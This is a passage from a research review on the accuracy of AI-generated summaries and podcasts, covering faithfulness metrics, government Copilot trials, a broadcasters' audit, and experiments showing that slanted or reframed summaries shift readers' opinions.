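The policy documents were government reports, which don't necessarily contain disputes between experts, so their reassuring score may not apply to contested arguments. Dutta and colleagues suggest that the differences between fields depend on models' prior knowledge. If so, a model summarizing a widely discussed subject such as AI regulation would have plenty of outside material to add, and the result for academic papers might be a better guide.

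They also scored each transcript once for coverage, from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.81, Qwen2.5-72B 4.37 and Llama 3.3 2.75. Llama's transcripts were about as faithful as those of Qwen2.5-72B, so a faithfulness score alone would not have shown how much they left out. GPT-4o graded all the transcripts, including its own, which may have raised its score. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, it also rated GPT-4o's transcripts as more faithful than its own, but that check did not include coverage.

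To test the judge, ten students rated 328 turns from 30 of the documents. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.69, just high enough for tentative conclusions by the usual convention. GPT-4o's scores correlated with theirs at 0.63, and at 0.68 for policy documents. The best of the older automatic measures, which counts shared words, reached only 0.43. The judge is therefore good enough to compare models over thousands of turns, but not reliable enough for an office to use it to approve or reject a single sentence.

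Averages also hide serious errors. Suppose a podcast has 30 turns, of which 27 score 5 and three score 1:

(27 × 5 + 3 × 1) ÷ 30 = 4.6

A podcast with 18 turns scored 5 and 12 scored 4 averages 4.6 and contains only minor inferences. Another podcast can have the same average with three turns that contradict the source or have nothing to do with it. An official would need to know how many turns scored badly and where in the podcast they came, but Dutta and colleagues report averages by model and field, not by position.

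The test's scale penalizes unsupported claims but doesn't mention certainty, so a turn that drops a "may" could still score 4 as a minor inference. A turn-by-turn score also can't measure balance or detect an omitted objection. The coverage score might reflect the omission, but it is a single number for everything important in the document. The test used only transcripts, so it could not measure tone of voice. Its strongest model dates from 2024.

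### Detecting and rewriting unfaithful turns

Dutta and colleagues also built a remedy they call catch-n-repair. A small model checks each turn as soon as the main model writes it. If the small model flags the turn as unfaithful, the main model rewrites it using only facts stated in the source. The conversation then continues from the corrected turn, so later turns don't build on the error.

To train the checker, the researchers prompted Llama 3.1 70B to write podcasts that included outside knowledge and plausible but unsupported details. The same model then scored the turns. The researchers used turns that scored 4 or 5 as faithful examples and the rest as unfaithful ones, about 27,000 in all.

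The researchers tested the remedy on 40 new documents, half from the five fields in the training data and half from other areas, such as exam evaluations. GPT-4o's average rose from 4.2 to 4.4 in the training fields and from 4.0 to 4.4 in the other areas, while its coverage fell by only 0.1 in each. The smallest gain, 0.1 for Qwen2.5-14B in the training fields, is too small to mean much given how widely scores varied between documents.

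The checker is the weak point, with an F1 score of 67.3% on unfaithful turns. F1 combines the share of unfaithful turns the checker catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If these shares were equal, the checker would miss about a third of unfaithful turns, and about a third of its warnings would be false alarms. It might perform differently in real use, because the test turns came from a model instructed to add unsupported material.

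For contested arguments, this method should help most with invented advice and claims that no expert made. It can't restore a missing objection, and it would let through any distortion that the training scores treated as minor, possibly including lost hedges. Each rewrite also gives the model another chance to make a claim sound more certain, as in the tests of repeated paraphrasing by Belem and colleagues.

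### Errors near the end

Two smaller tests suggest that position affects accuracy. In a 2025 study, planetary scientists Ian Flynn and Sean Peters used NotebookLM to make podcasts from three papers about volcanoes on Mars: a five-page letter, a 29-page research paper and a 23-page review. *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher*, published on the University of Pittsburgh's news site, Pittwire, describes the study. Flynn and Peters praised the plain language and found the analogies "fairly accurate and creative", but every podcast contained errors, always at the end.

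The first paper identified a small volcanic feature. By the end of its podcast, the hosts had moved on to liquid water and possible life on Mars, neither of which was among the paper's conclusions. Other errors were harder for non-experts to notice. Three podcasts on one subject can't show how common the pattern is, but a philosopher who studies medical evidence found something similar.

*NotebookLM: Cast with Care*, by the philosopher Blunt, describes podcasts made from Blunt's own papers. One paper criticizes the pyramids that doctors use to rank types of medical evidence. It mentions that GRADE, a more sophisticated system, avoids some of their crudeness, although Blunt considers GRADE deeply flawed too. Late in the podcast about this paper, the hosts turned this remark into a wholehearted endorsement of GRADE.

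The other podcast reversed a paper's conclusion. According to the paper, the medical community ignored useful evidence about the cancer drug temozolomide because the evidence came from a later analysis of one group of patients and not from the trial's main result. In the podcast, the later analysis gave doctors what they needed to reform treatment. Blunt thinks the format favors a happy ending, a life lesson or at least a practical suggestion.

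This is one author's undated account, but it matters more for policy than the Mars example because the papers take sides in a dispute. A podcast could similarly present an expert who says one regulation is less bad than another as a supporter of the first. Listeners would hear this error at the end, when the hosts give the takeaways.

The closing lesson is one plausible cause. If the format calls for an uplifting conclusion and the source has none, the model has to invent one. The length of the conversation is another possible cause. Each new turn depends partly on the earlier ones, so an analogy or a small exaggeration can lead to a larger exaggeration. Rettberg saw this in the podcast about the Norwegian university, where the hosts withheld the university's name for privacy and then began to describe ordinary board papers as a hidden story.

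### Why engagement and trust ratings do not measure accuracy

Many studies ask listeners whether they liked or trusted a podcast. Moons and colleagues (2025) used NotebookLM to turn ten articles from a cardiovascular nursing journal into podcasts of 5 to 17 minutes. They sent each podcast to an author of the article without mentioning AI, then followed up with a questionnaire and an interview. The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reports that half of the authors thought the hosts were human. Most also called the podcasts reliable.

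These authors knew the sources better than anyone, so their trust deserves some weight. But they also reported inaccuracies, missing context and hype words such as "groundbreaking". One podcast confused the management of heart failure with its diagnosis, according to Optics and Photonics News' *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication*. An author can reasonably call a podcast with one such error reliable overall because the author knows which part to ignore, but an official new to the subject does not. Mistaking the hosts for humans shows that the voices were convincing, not that the content was accurate.

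A larger study asked about accuracy and omissions separately. Shoulders, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts*, had 230 pharmacy students judge short NotebookLM podcasts from 2024 about clinical trials they had already studied in class. While 73% called their podcast accurate, 77% of those who answered the question about omissions said it left out important information, and 32% of those who answered the question about misleading content said it was misleading. Given these counts, at least 107 of the 230 students must have said both that the podcast was accurate and that it left out something important.

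The students were novices, nobody checked their answers, and asking them directly about omissions may have encouraged them to find some. Their answers also varied by trial. Only 20% found the podcast about a food supplement misleading, compared with 48% for one about whether painkillers work about as well as antibiotics. Shoulders and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory.

Some rating forms omit accuracy. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators* (Yasuhara, Kasai and colleagues, 2026), six physicians rated two Japanese podcasts on seven qualities, including production, usefulness and interest, but not on whether the podcasts represented their sources correctly. The podcasts scored well for production and usefulness, though the specialists in medical education warned in written comments that listeners who knew the field might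 find the content oversimplified.

Ratings of one product are also a poor guide to another. In WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works*, a law librarian compared two podcasts of her own article. The one from Academia.edu, a site for sharing research, missed most of the main themes and added a plug for the site. NotebookLM's version covered all the main themes.

Testing what listeners learn would be more informative than asking what they think of the podcast. *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts Versus Traditional Reading for Learning From Medical Articles* describes a plan to do this with resident physicians. An experiment on officials could likewise include a group that hears a podcast.

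### A measure of framing drift

If podcasts tend to go wrong near the end, a useful test has to record where the changes occur. Framing drift is a movement of the framing away from the source's over the course of a long text. To measure it, an evaluator can divide the transcript into segments, match each one to the source passage it retells, and score both for stance. Stance runs from −1 (strongly against the proposal) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (strongly for it). For each segment,

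change in stance = stance of the segment − stance of the matching passage

and for the whole podcast,

framing drift = average change in the second half − average change in the first half

The evaluator does the same for certainty and plots both changes by position. If a segment has no matching passage, such as an invented lesson, the evaluator scores its stance against the whole source. It doesn't score the segment's certainty, because there is no original claim to compare it with.

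The table applies this to an invented podcast about the approval passage. The scores are also invented.

| Segment | Podcast wording | Stance: source → podcast | Change in stance | Change in certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Developers would need government approval before releasing advanced AI models." | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "A security researcher is for it, because these models may help attackers find weaknesses faster than defenders patch them." | +0.5 → +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
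| 3 | "So is a model tester, who thinks developers' own tests probably miss some dangerous abilities. It's like marking your own homework!" | +0.5 → +0.7 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | "Now, a network defender does point out that approval could slow down a few tools." | −0.5 → −0.3 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | "And a former regulator reminds us that agencies will have to hire some experts." | −0.5 → −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
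| 6 | "Which is kind of inspiring, right? Everyone wants safe AI, and approval is how we get there." | 0 → +0.8 | +0.8 | No match |

The average change in stance is 0.07 in the first half and 0.47 in the second, so the framing drift is 0.40 in favor of the proposal. The drift in certainty is 0.20. All four experts appear, and most sentences are close to the source. On Dutta and colleagues' scale, the six segments might score 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 1, for an average of 3.7. This average is only slightly below GPT-4o's, and it wouldn't show that the podcast ended by endorsing the proposal.

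Comparing each segment with its own passage is important because the source's tone may also change. The approval passage presents the supporters first and the opponents second, so a perfectly faithful podcast would sound less favorable in its second half but have zero drift. A podcast that tilted every segment by the same amount would also have zero drift, so the evaluator should report the average change over the whole podcast too, which is 0.27 here. Detecting missing objections still requires a separate checklist.

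Nobody has validated this measure on podcasts. The evaluator should hide from the model judge which text is the source and where in the podcast a segment comes from, and have people score a sample to check the judge's results. Because the same document can produce very different podcasts, the evaluator needs several from each source. For some segments, one group of raters should hear the audio and another should only read the transcript, since a sarcastic or excited voice can change the stance of an accurate sentence.

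Comparing the podcast with a written summary of the same source by the same model would show how much of any drift comes from the podcast format. A second podcast, made with an instruction to stop after the last expert's argument and leave out the closing lesson, would test whether the happy ending causes the drift. If its early segments stay faithful and its later ones still drift, the length of the conversation is the more likely cause.

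## Trials in government and audits of deployed assistants

Several governments have published evaluations of AI assistants that their staff use to summarize documents. Most collected staff opinions of the tool, and very few compared summaries with their sources. The evaluations are therefore good evidence about how officials use summaries but weak evidence about whether the summaries are accurate.

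### How much officials use the tools

Four evaluations studied Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The largest, the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), covered 20,000 UK government employees in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. About 80% of licence holders used Copilot at least once a month. Of the 7,115 survey respondents, 39% said they used it several times a day.

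People who answer such surveys may be keener users than their colleagues. In the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), 65% of surveyed users reported using Copilot daily. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used Microsoft's records, which don't depend on who answers a survey, and found that only about 30% of licence holders used it on a typical working day. That pilot covered 1,000 licences over the same three months as the cross-government trial.

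The Department for Business and Trade also asked its Copilot licence holders to keep a diary for a week and received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%. The diaries recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot. Of these, 16% were transcripts or summaries of meetings, 11% were summaries of emails and similar messages, 8% were drafts of reports or briefings, and only 3% were summaries of research. Summarizing was a common use, but few of the summaries resembled a summary of an expert dispute written for an official.

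Licence counts also exclude people who only read what the model writes. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluation of a trial of generative artificial intelligence (Copilot)* (2025) describes a 14-week trial with 218 staff in 2024. Some participants were unsure how to tell their managers that they had used Copilot, particularly for briefs and reports. A senior official without a licence could therefore rely on a model's summary without knowing that a model had written it.

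These figures come from civil servants in ordinary departments. The 12 UK organisations included the Foreign Office and the Home Office but not the Ministry of Defence, and none of the four trials covered a legislature. Defence staff might also get different results from the same tool, because Treasury participants found that Copilot worked less well under their department's security restrictions, and defence networks usually have tighter ones.

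Use has probably grown since these trials. The Department for Work and Pensions published its evaluation in January 2026, but its surveys date from February and March 2025. A month later, the department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot with fewer features.

### What the trials measured

| Trial | What the evaluators collected | Comparison with non-users | Check of summaries against sources |
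|---|---|---|---|
| 12 UK organisations | 7,115 survey replies, usage records, five focus groups | No | No |
| UK trade department | 300 diaries, usage records, 19 interviews | Only in interviews and short tasks | Only in one short task with five people |
| UK pensions department | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, 19 interviews | Yes | No |
| Australian Treasury | Surveys before, during and after the trial, focus groups, case studies, a log of problems | No | No |

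The best-known result is that Copilot saved UK officials 26 minutes a day. Users estimated their own savings by choosing a range, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The Government Digital Service then averaged the answers, using the midpoint of each range and 60 minutes for the top one.

The Department for Work and Pensions compared Copilot users with non-users and estimated that the tool saved an average of 19 minutes a day on each of eight tasks, ranging from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information. Because the 19 minutes is a per-task average, it shouldn't be compared with estimates of total time saved per day. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes a day, but only 30% of users said Copilot saved them more than an hour. The average also depends heavily on the statistical model. It was 10 minutes with no adjustments, and rose from 11 to 19 when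 the department adjusted for interest in AI.

The Department for Business and Trade counted savings more strictly, subtracting the time people spent on results they never used and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. For summaries of research, this cut the average saving from 1.6 hours to 0.8. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity, but it had collected little data on this.

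None of these figures measures accuracy. A summary that drops every objection may take less time to read than one that keeps them.

### Errors that users noticed

Some of the errors users reported were of the kinds that matter most for contested arguments. Treasury staff reported that Copilot had attributed statements in a document to the wrong source. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions noticed wrong emphasis and overly general summaries, but usually considered these manageable. In the cross-government trial, policy teams had difficulty when their sources "contained multiple contrasting opinions". This was the closest any of the four trials came to addressing expert disputes, and the Government Digital Service gave no examples or error rate.

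In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, 22% of respondents said they had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact. Another 43% said they had not, and the rest were unsure, hadn't used the tool or didn't answer. Because the 22% is a share of people, it doesn't measure how many summaries contained errors. Microsoft recorded an average of 72 actions per user over the whole pilot, which suggests about 40 by the time of the diaries. If each action independently had a 0.6% chance of producing a falsehood that the user noticed, about 22% of users would have noticed at least one. The true error rate could be far higher, because this calculation covers only errors that users noticed.

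Whether people catch an error depends on what they already know. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 85% of users rated the accuracy of Copilot's meeting notes as good or very good. Interviewees said they trusted its output most when they knew the material and could check it. But they especially valued summaries when they had been away or had too much to read, and so couldn't check them from memory.

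Omissions are the hardest errors to notice here. An adviser whose summary of the approval dispute left out the doubts about staffing would still rate it as accurate, say it saved time and answer "no" when asked about false information. Surveying more people would not reveal the problem.

Some users in the Department for Business and Trade's pilot also said they might check output less thoroughly if they weren't going to share it. Summaries that officials read only to form an opinion may therefore get the least checking, even though they are the most likely to change an official's mind.

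### Two small blind comparisons

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, ran a trial in which assessors scored summaries without knowing who or what had written them. ASIC told reporters that reading every submission to parliamentary inquiries had become too onerous, according to RNZ (2024). It hired Amazon Web Services to test whether a model could help. The test took place in January and February 2024, according to a description by ASIC quoted by interest.co.nz.

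Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model that is now several generations old, summarized submissions to an inquiry into audit and consultancy firms, focusing on recommendations, calls for more regulation and mentions of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). Ten ASIC staff did the same task. The human summaries scored 81% and the model's 47%, according to a news report reproduced in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*.

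Riotact (2024) reports that the assessors found the model's summaries contained wrong information and missed nuance and emphasis. ASIC concluded that such summaries could create extra work, partly because staff would have to check the facts and the original submissions sometimes presented the information better (iStart, *GenAI summarising may lead to more work*).

The scores are out of date and provide little evidence about current models, and the sample was tiny. Language Log's account gives five submissions, while FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* reports that ASIC loaded around 50 into the system. Both figures could be right if assessors scored only some of the submissions. The method is still worth copying because the assessors could find errors that an ordinary user would miss.

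The Department for Business and Trade's short task gave the opposite result. Three people with Copilot and two without it summarized the main similarities and differences between two reports, and an analyst scored the summaries without knowing who had used Copilot. The Copilot users averaged 4 out of 5 for accuracy, and the others averaged 2.5. The Copilot users also finished in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others.

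The comparison group had only two people, so one weak performance could explain much of the gap, and the department itself advises caution. ASIC's assessors scored the model's own summaries, whereas the department's analyst scored work that people had produced with Copilot and could correct before submitting. Of the tasks in the four trials, comparing two reports is the closest to following an expert dispute, but accuracy meant only that the summary answered the set questions correctly. Neither test separately scored whether summaries left out objections.

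### The broadcasters' audit

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, organised a much larger check by knowledgeable readers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 media organisations, including the BBC, in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

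The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31%, and major inaccuracies affected 20%, Library Learning Space reports. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly in sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall rate is higher than that of a typical assistant in the test.

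The EBU (2025) describes this second round of the project as an expansion of a BBC study from February 2025. Results improved somewhat between the two rounds. The second appears to be the latest, since Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures when the EBU called for rules on AI-generated news in July 2026. Those figures are for assistants from 2025 and may not apply to current ones.

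The audit's 20% rate of major inaccuracies is far higher than the rate at which UK officials noticed falsehoods. The journalists knew the subject and were looking for errors, but they also set a harder task. An assistant answering a news question has to find its own sources, as the research assistants in the *DeepTRACE* audit did, while an official often supplies the document. When Xia and colleagues tested AI browsers on articles that were already open, only about 2% of the sampled sentences contradicted the article. That figure is lower partly because it counts sentences instead of whole answers.

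The broadcasters also have a stake in the result. The EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism, and high error rates help its case. This is a reason to want an independent repeat, but thousands of individual judgments support the findings, so it does not justify dismissing them.

The project's error categories may be more useful for policy work than its percentages. A companion toolkit from the EBU lists over-confident tone, inaccurate claims about sources, and answers that change too much with the wording of the question, including sycophantic ones. A department could use these as a checklist for its own briefs, but it would need to add omitted objections and unequal space for the two sides. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right while failing on context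 and judgement.

### Adding a source check to a government trial

A department already running a trial could test at modest cost whether summaries lose objections. It would draw a random sample of summaries that staff had requested, because examples that users volunteer are likely to be unusually good or bad. A policy specialist would read each source and list its main arguments, objections and replies, then read the summary and mark which items were still there. The specialist would read the source first because a reader who starts with the summary may accept its selection of what is important. If 30% of 100 sampled summaries had lost a main objection, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points.

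The sample should also include summaries written by people, who leave out qualifications too, as the UK government did when it reported on its own trial. The Government Digital Service explained in the body of its report that the time savings were self-reported, but not in the executive summary, where it gave the figure of 26 minutes. The ministerial statement to Parliament (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025) also gave the figure without this qualification. It listed some limitations, including that 17% of users saw no clear time saving, but not that policy teams had difficulty with contrasting opinions.

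## Randomized experiments on readers' opinions

The government trials show that officials read model-written summaries, but not whether the summaries change their opinions. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different texts and then asking for their opinions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups too large to be chance must come from the texts. Most participants so far have been members of the public reading about health, history or household products, and none of the experiments described here used a dispute among AI or security experts.

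Several experiments report their results as Cohen's d, which puts different answer scales on a common footing:

d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

By convention, a d of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means 58% of one group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the text had no effect.

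### What each comparison measures

An experiment can show that a summary influenced readers without showing that the model distorted anything. Whether it also shows distortion depends on what the comparison group read. The table uses the invented dispute about government approval of AI models.

| Comparison | One group reads | The other group reads | A difference in opinion measures |
|---|---|---|---|
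| Summary against no summary | The four experts' statements with a summary above them | The statements alone | The effect of adding that summary, including any slant |
| Slanted against neutral summary | A summary that stresses the costs of approval | A summary that gives both sides equal weight | The effect of the slant |
| Summary against its source | The summary alone | The statements alone | What changed when the model summarized |

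An experiment can isolate the effect of summarizing only by comparing a summary with its own source. A faithful summary of a one-sided report may well change readers' minds, but that effect comes from the report rather than from the summarizing.

### Summaries added to a page of search results

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 US adults a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral. Of the participants, 396 saw only these results, and the others also saw a 100-word summary by GPT-4o at the top or in the middle of the page. The researchers had told GPT-4o to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms.

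Participants then answered questions on six-point scales about their attitude to the product or practice, their likely behavior and a related policy, such as restricting sales of raw milk. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved the average answer toward the summary's position, compared with no summary.

| Outcome | Benefits-only summary | Harms-only summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (d = 0.25) | 0.40 points (d = 0.27) |
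| Likely behavior | 0.15 points (d = 0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (d = 0.21) |
| Policy view | 0.06 points (d = 0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (d = 0.23) |

According to the study's abstract, the summaries influenced all three outcomes, but the benefits-only summaries clearly changed only attitudes. The differences between the two columns were not statistically significant, so the results also don't show that warnings of harm persuade better.

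The summaries added no information to the page, and people spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one. The effect must therefore come from emphasis and repetition. An official who receives a slanted summary with the full statements attached could be affected in the same way.

Readers of the benefits-only and harms-only summaries differed only in which side they saw, so the 0.77-point gap between their attitudes afterward estimates the effect of slant alone. The gap is between two extremes, but one-sided answers were common in the *DeepTRACE* audit of AI research assistants. Because every summary in the experiment was one-sided, it can't show what effect a neutral summary would have had.

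Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a smaller effect. It increased the attitude shift from harms-only summaries by 0.26 points, but the increase for benefits-only summaries was not significant. Position made no measurable difference to likely behavior or policy views.

A summary can also influence readers without arguing for a side. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated online discussions of political topics. Seeing the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed made readers conform to the majority more than reading the comments alone did. Written summaries of polarized threads gave readers a mistaken impression of balance, and readers changed their opinions less.

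Both effects could occur in summaries of an expert dispute. The statement "most experts oppose approval" encourages readers to judge the question by how many experts are on each side, while giving each side a paragraph can make experts look evenly divided when most of them agree. The sample was small, though, and an anonymous commenter has less authority than a named expert.

Xu and colleagues kept the search results in view, but in practice people often read only the summary. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, where a feature that summarized hotel reviews raised purchase rates. Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. Officials who use summaries may likewise cover more reports but read each one less closely, which would give them fewer chances to notice an objection that the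 summary left out.

### AI accounts of history compared with Wikipedia

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's ordinary framing can change readers' opinions even when its facts are right. They randomly assigned 1,912 people, recruited to resemble the US population, to read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

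One group read text from Wikipedia, and the other three read default, liberal or conservative accounts by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it a set of political opinions taken from survey data. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

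| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Whose opinions differed significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | d = 0.14 | The whole sample, but no single group |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | d = 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | d = −0.13 | The whole sample, mainly because of conservatives |

The default accounts moved the average by a tenth of a point, as much as if one reader in ten had moved by a full point. The two averages, 3.47 and 3.57, are both about halfway between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal". Shu and colleagues describe the difference as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which makes a small change sound like a change of category.

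The result for the default accounts is also the least certain. The researchers found no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an effect in the whole sample. The liberal version shifted opinions in all three groups by similar amounts (0.18 to 0.21 points), so the evidence that deliberate framing influences readers is stronger.

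Wikipedia was a comparison text, not the source GPT-4o was summarizing. Its editors also choose what to emphasize, so the experiment shows that the two accounts had different effects but not which was closer to what historians think. The researchers found that GPT-4o tended toward liberal framing for many similar events, including anti-union protests, even when it was not told to act as a historian. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and other models may lean differently or less.

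The facts were accurate in every version, so a fact-checker would have approved all of them, like the reframed summary of the approval dispute.

### How often summaries change framing

Only one experiment in this section compared summaries with their own sources, and it grew out of a study of framing. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labeled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and a summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases on average. The final version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, added two models and reported 26.42%.

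| Model | Product reviews with changed framing | News interviews with changed framing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |

The two added models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, account for the whole increase in the average. They are newer than the other four but still far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, so the table is weak evidence of what an official would get from a model today.

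Some of the apparent changes are probably labeling errors. On a test set of 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If GPT-4o-mini made independent errors on a review and its summary, about 15% of pairs would seem to change even if every summary were perfect, which is close to the rate of change measured for three of the models. Labeling errors should account for fewer changes than this, because a review that is hard to label probably has a summary hard to label in the same way.

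Other changes may be reasonable. In one example, a customer liked a tablet's apps and price but complained about its storage, battery and speakers, and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral but labeled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative. The summary omitted the line "I still really enjoy it most of the time", but a reader who wants to know the customer's verdict might prefer the summary to the original review.

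Telling models to be unbiased and keep the original sentiment barely helped. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced framing changes from 21.9% to 21.0% in news interviews but raised them from 14.5% to 15.2% in product reviews.

### Readers of reviews and readers of summaries

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* reports an experiment in which 70 people read either original product reviews or model-written summaries of them. The original reviews were neutral or negative, and the summaries had turned them positive. People who read the summaries chose the product about 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

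According to the paper's abstract, people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading a summary, but the difference is about 32 percentage points. In relative terms, readers of summaries chose the product about 60% more often.

The researchers picked cases that would show a large effect. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* says they chose examples with "extreme framing changes". In the first four models' summaries of product reviews, only about 4% moved from neutral or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. If 4% of summaries raise purchases by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average increase across all summaries is

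0.04 × 32 = 1.3 percentage points

The experiment therefore shows how much a bad summary can matter, not how much summaries sway buyers in general. Both numbers are useful, because an official who reads a reversed summary of an important report gets the full effect.

Accounts of the task also differ. UC San Diego says participants reported whether they would buy a product, but ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* says they chose between two manufacturers. If they had to choose one, someone with no preference would pick each half the time, so 52% would mean the original reviews hardly influenced the choice. The 84% would then measure how many people preferred the product to a rival, and some of them might not have wanted either.

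The sample is small, but each person gave several answers. The published test result (χ² = 78) implies about 690 answers, or roughly ten per person, if the two groups gave equal numbers. The test treats all answers as independent, but answers from the same person tend to be alike. The result is therefore less certain than its very low p-value suggests, though a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

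The summaries were both shorter and more positive than the reviews, and no group read short, faithful summaries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the changed framing from the effect of brevity. An anonymous peer reviewer objected that the study did not compare the models with human summarizers. The researchers replied that companies use models at a scale where human summaries are not feasible. That answer works for millions of shopping reviews but less well for policy work, where a staff member could often have written the brief.

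### Confidence and detail

Omitted hedges are among the best-documented errors in model summaries, so it matters whether more confident wording persuades people more. A preregistered online experiment with 304 people varied how detailed and how confident an AI system's answers were. It distinguished belief switches, in which people changed sides, from belief shifts, in which they became more or less sure of a position. Detailed answers with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes. Highly confident answers tended to shift beliefs but produced fewer switches.

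A summary that deletes every "may" might therefore be less likely to change an opponent's mind than one that keeps a few. It could still make people who already agree more certain, which a survey that measured only support for a proposal would not detect. Applying the experiment's result to summaries that drop hedges is an inference, because the experiment compared AI answers with one another and did not use summaries.

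### Warnings and labels

If summaries can influence readers, warning them is an obvious protection. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters say. Participants discussed the belief over three rounds with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

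Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen and another read that AI systems can have biases that developers try to correct. The other two groups read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources close to the party each participant opposed. The stronger of these warnings also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

| Before the conversation | Drop in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Loss of persuasion |
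|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| Milder party warning | 0.93 | 23% |
| Stronger party warning | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% is 16% to 40%. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. Both party warnings worked significantly better than the general notice about bias, the kind of notice an office would be more likely to put on a summary.

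The true loss may be larger than 28%. The researchers selected people who held a belief fairly strongly, and such people tend to give milder answers when asked again, even without persuasion. Every group had a conversation, so nobody knows how much of the 1.20-point change would have happened anyway. If 0.20 points would have, the stronger warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00, or 34%.

A bigger concern is that the warnings led people to resist what most economists would call good advice. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more in defense of beliefs that the researchers had classed as misconceptions. The warning did not help them tell a sound argument from a slanted one. A similar warning on a policy summary might lead officials to reject the parts they already disliked. The stronger warning also made participants less supportive of politicians using AI to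 gather policy information (d = −0.24), so it affected their view of the tool as well as of one conversation.

The setting also differs from reading a written brief, because participants can push back and the model can answer each objection. The warning effect may therefore differ in size for people who read a brief.

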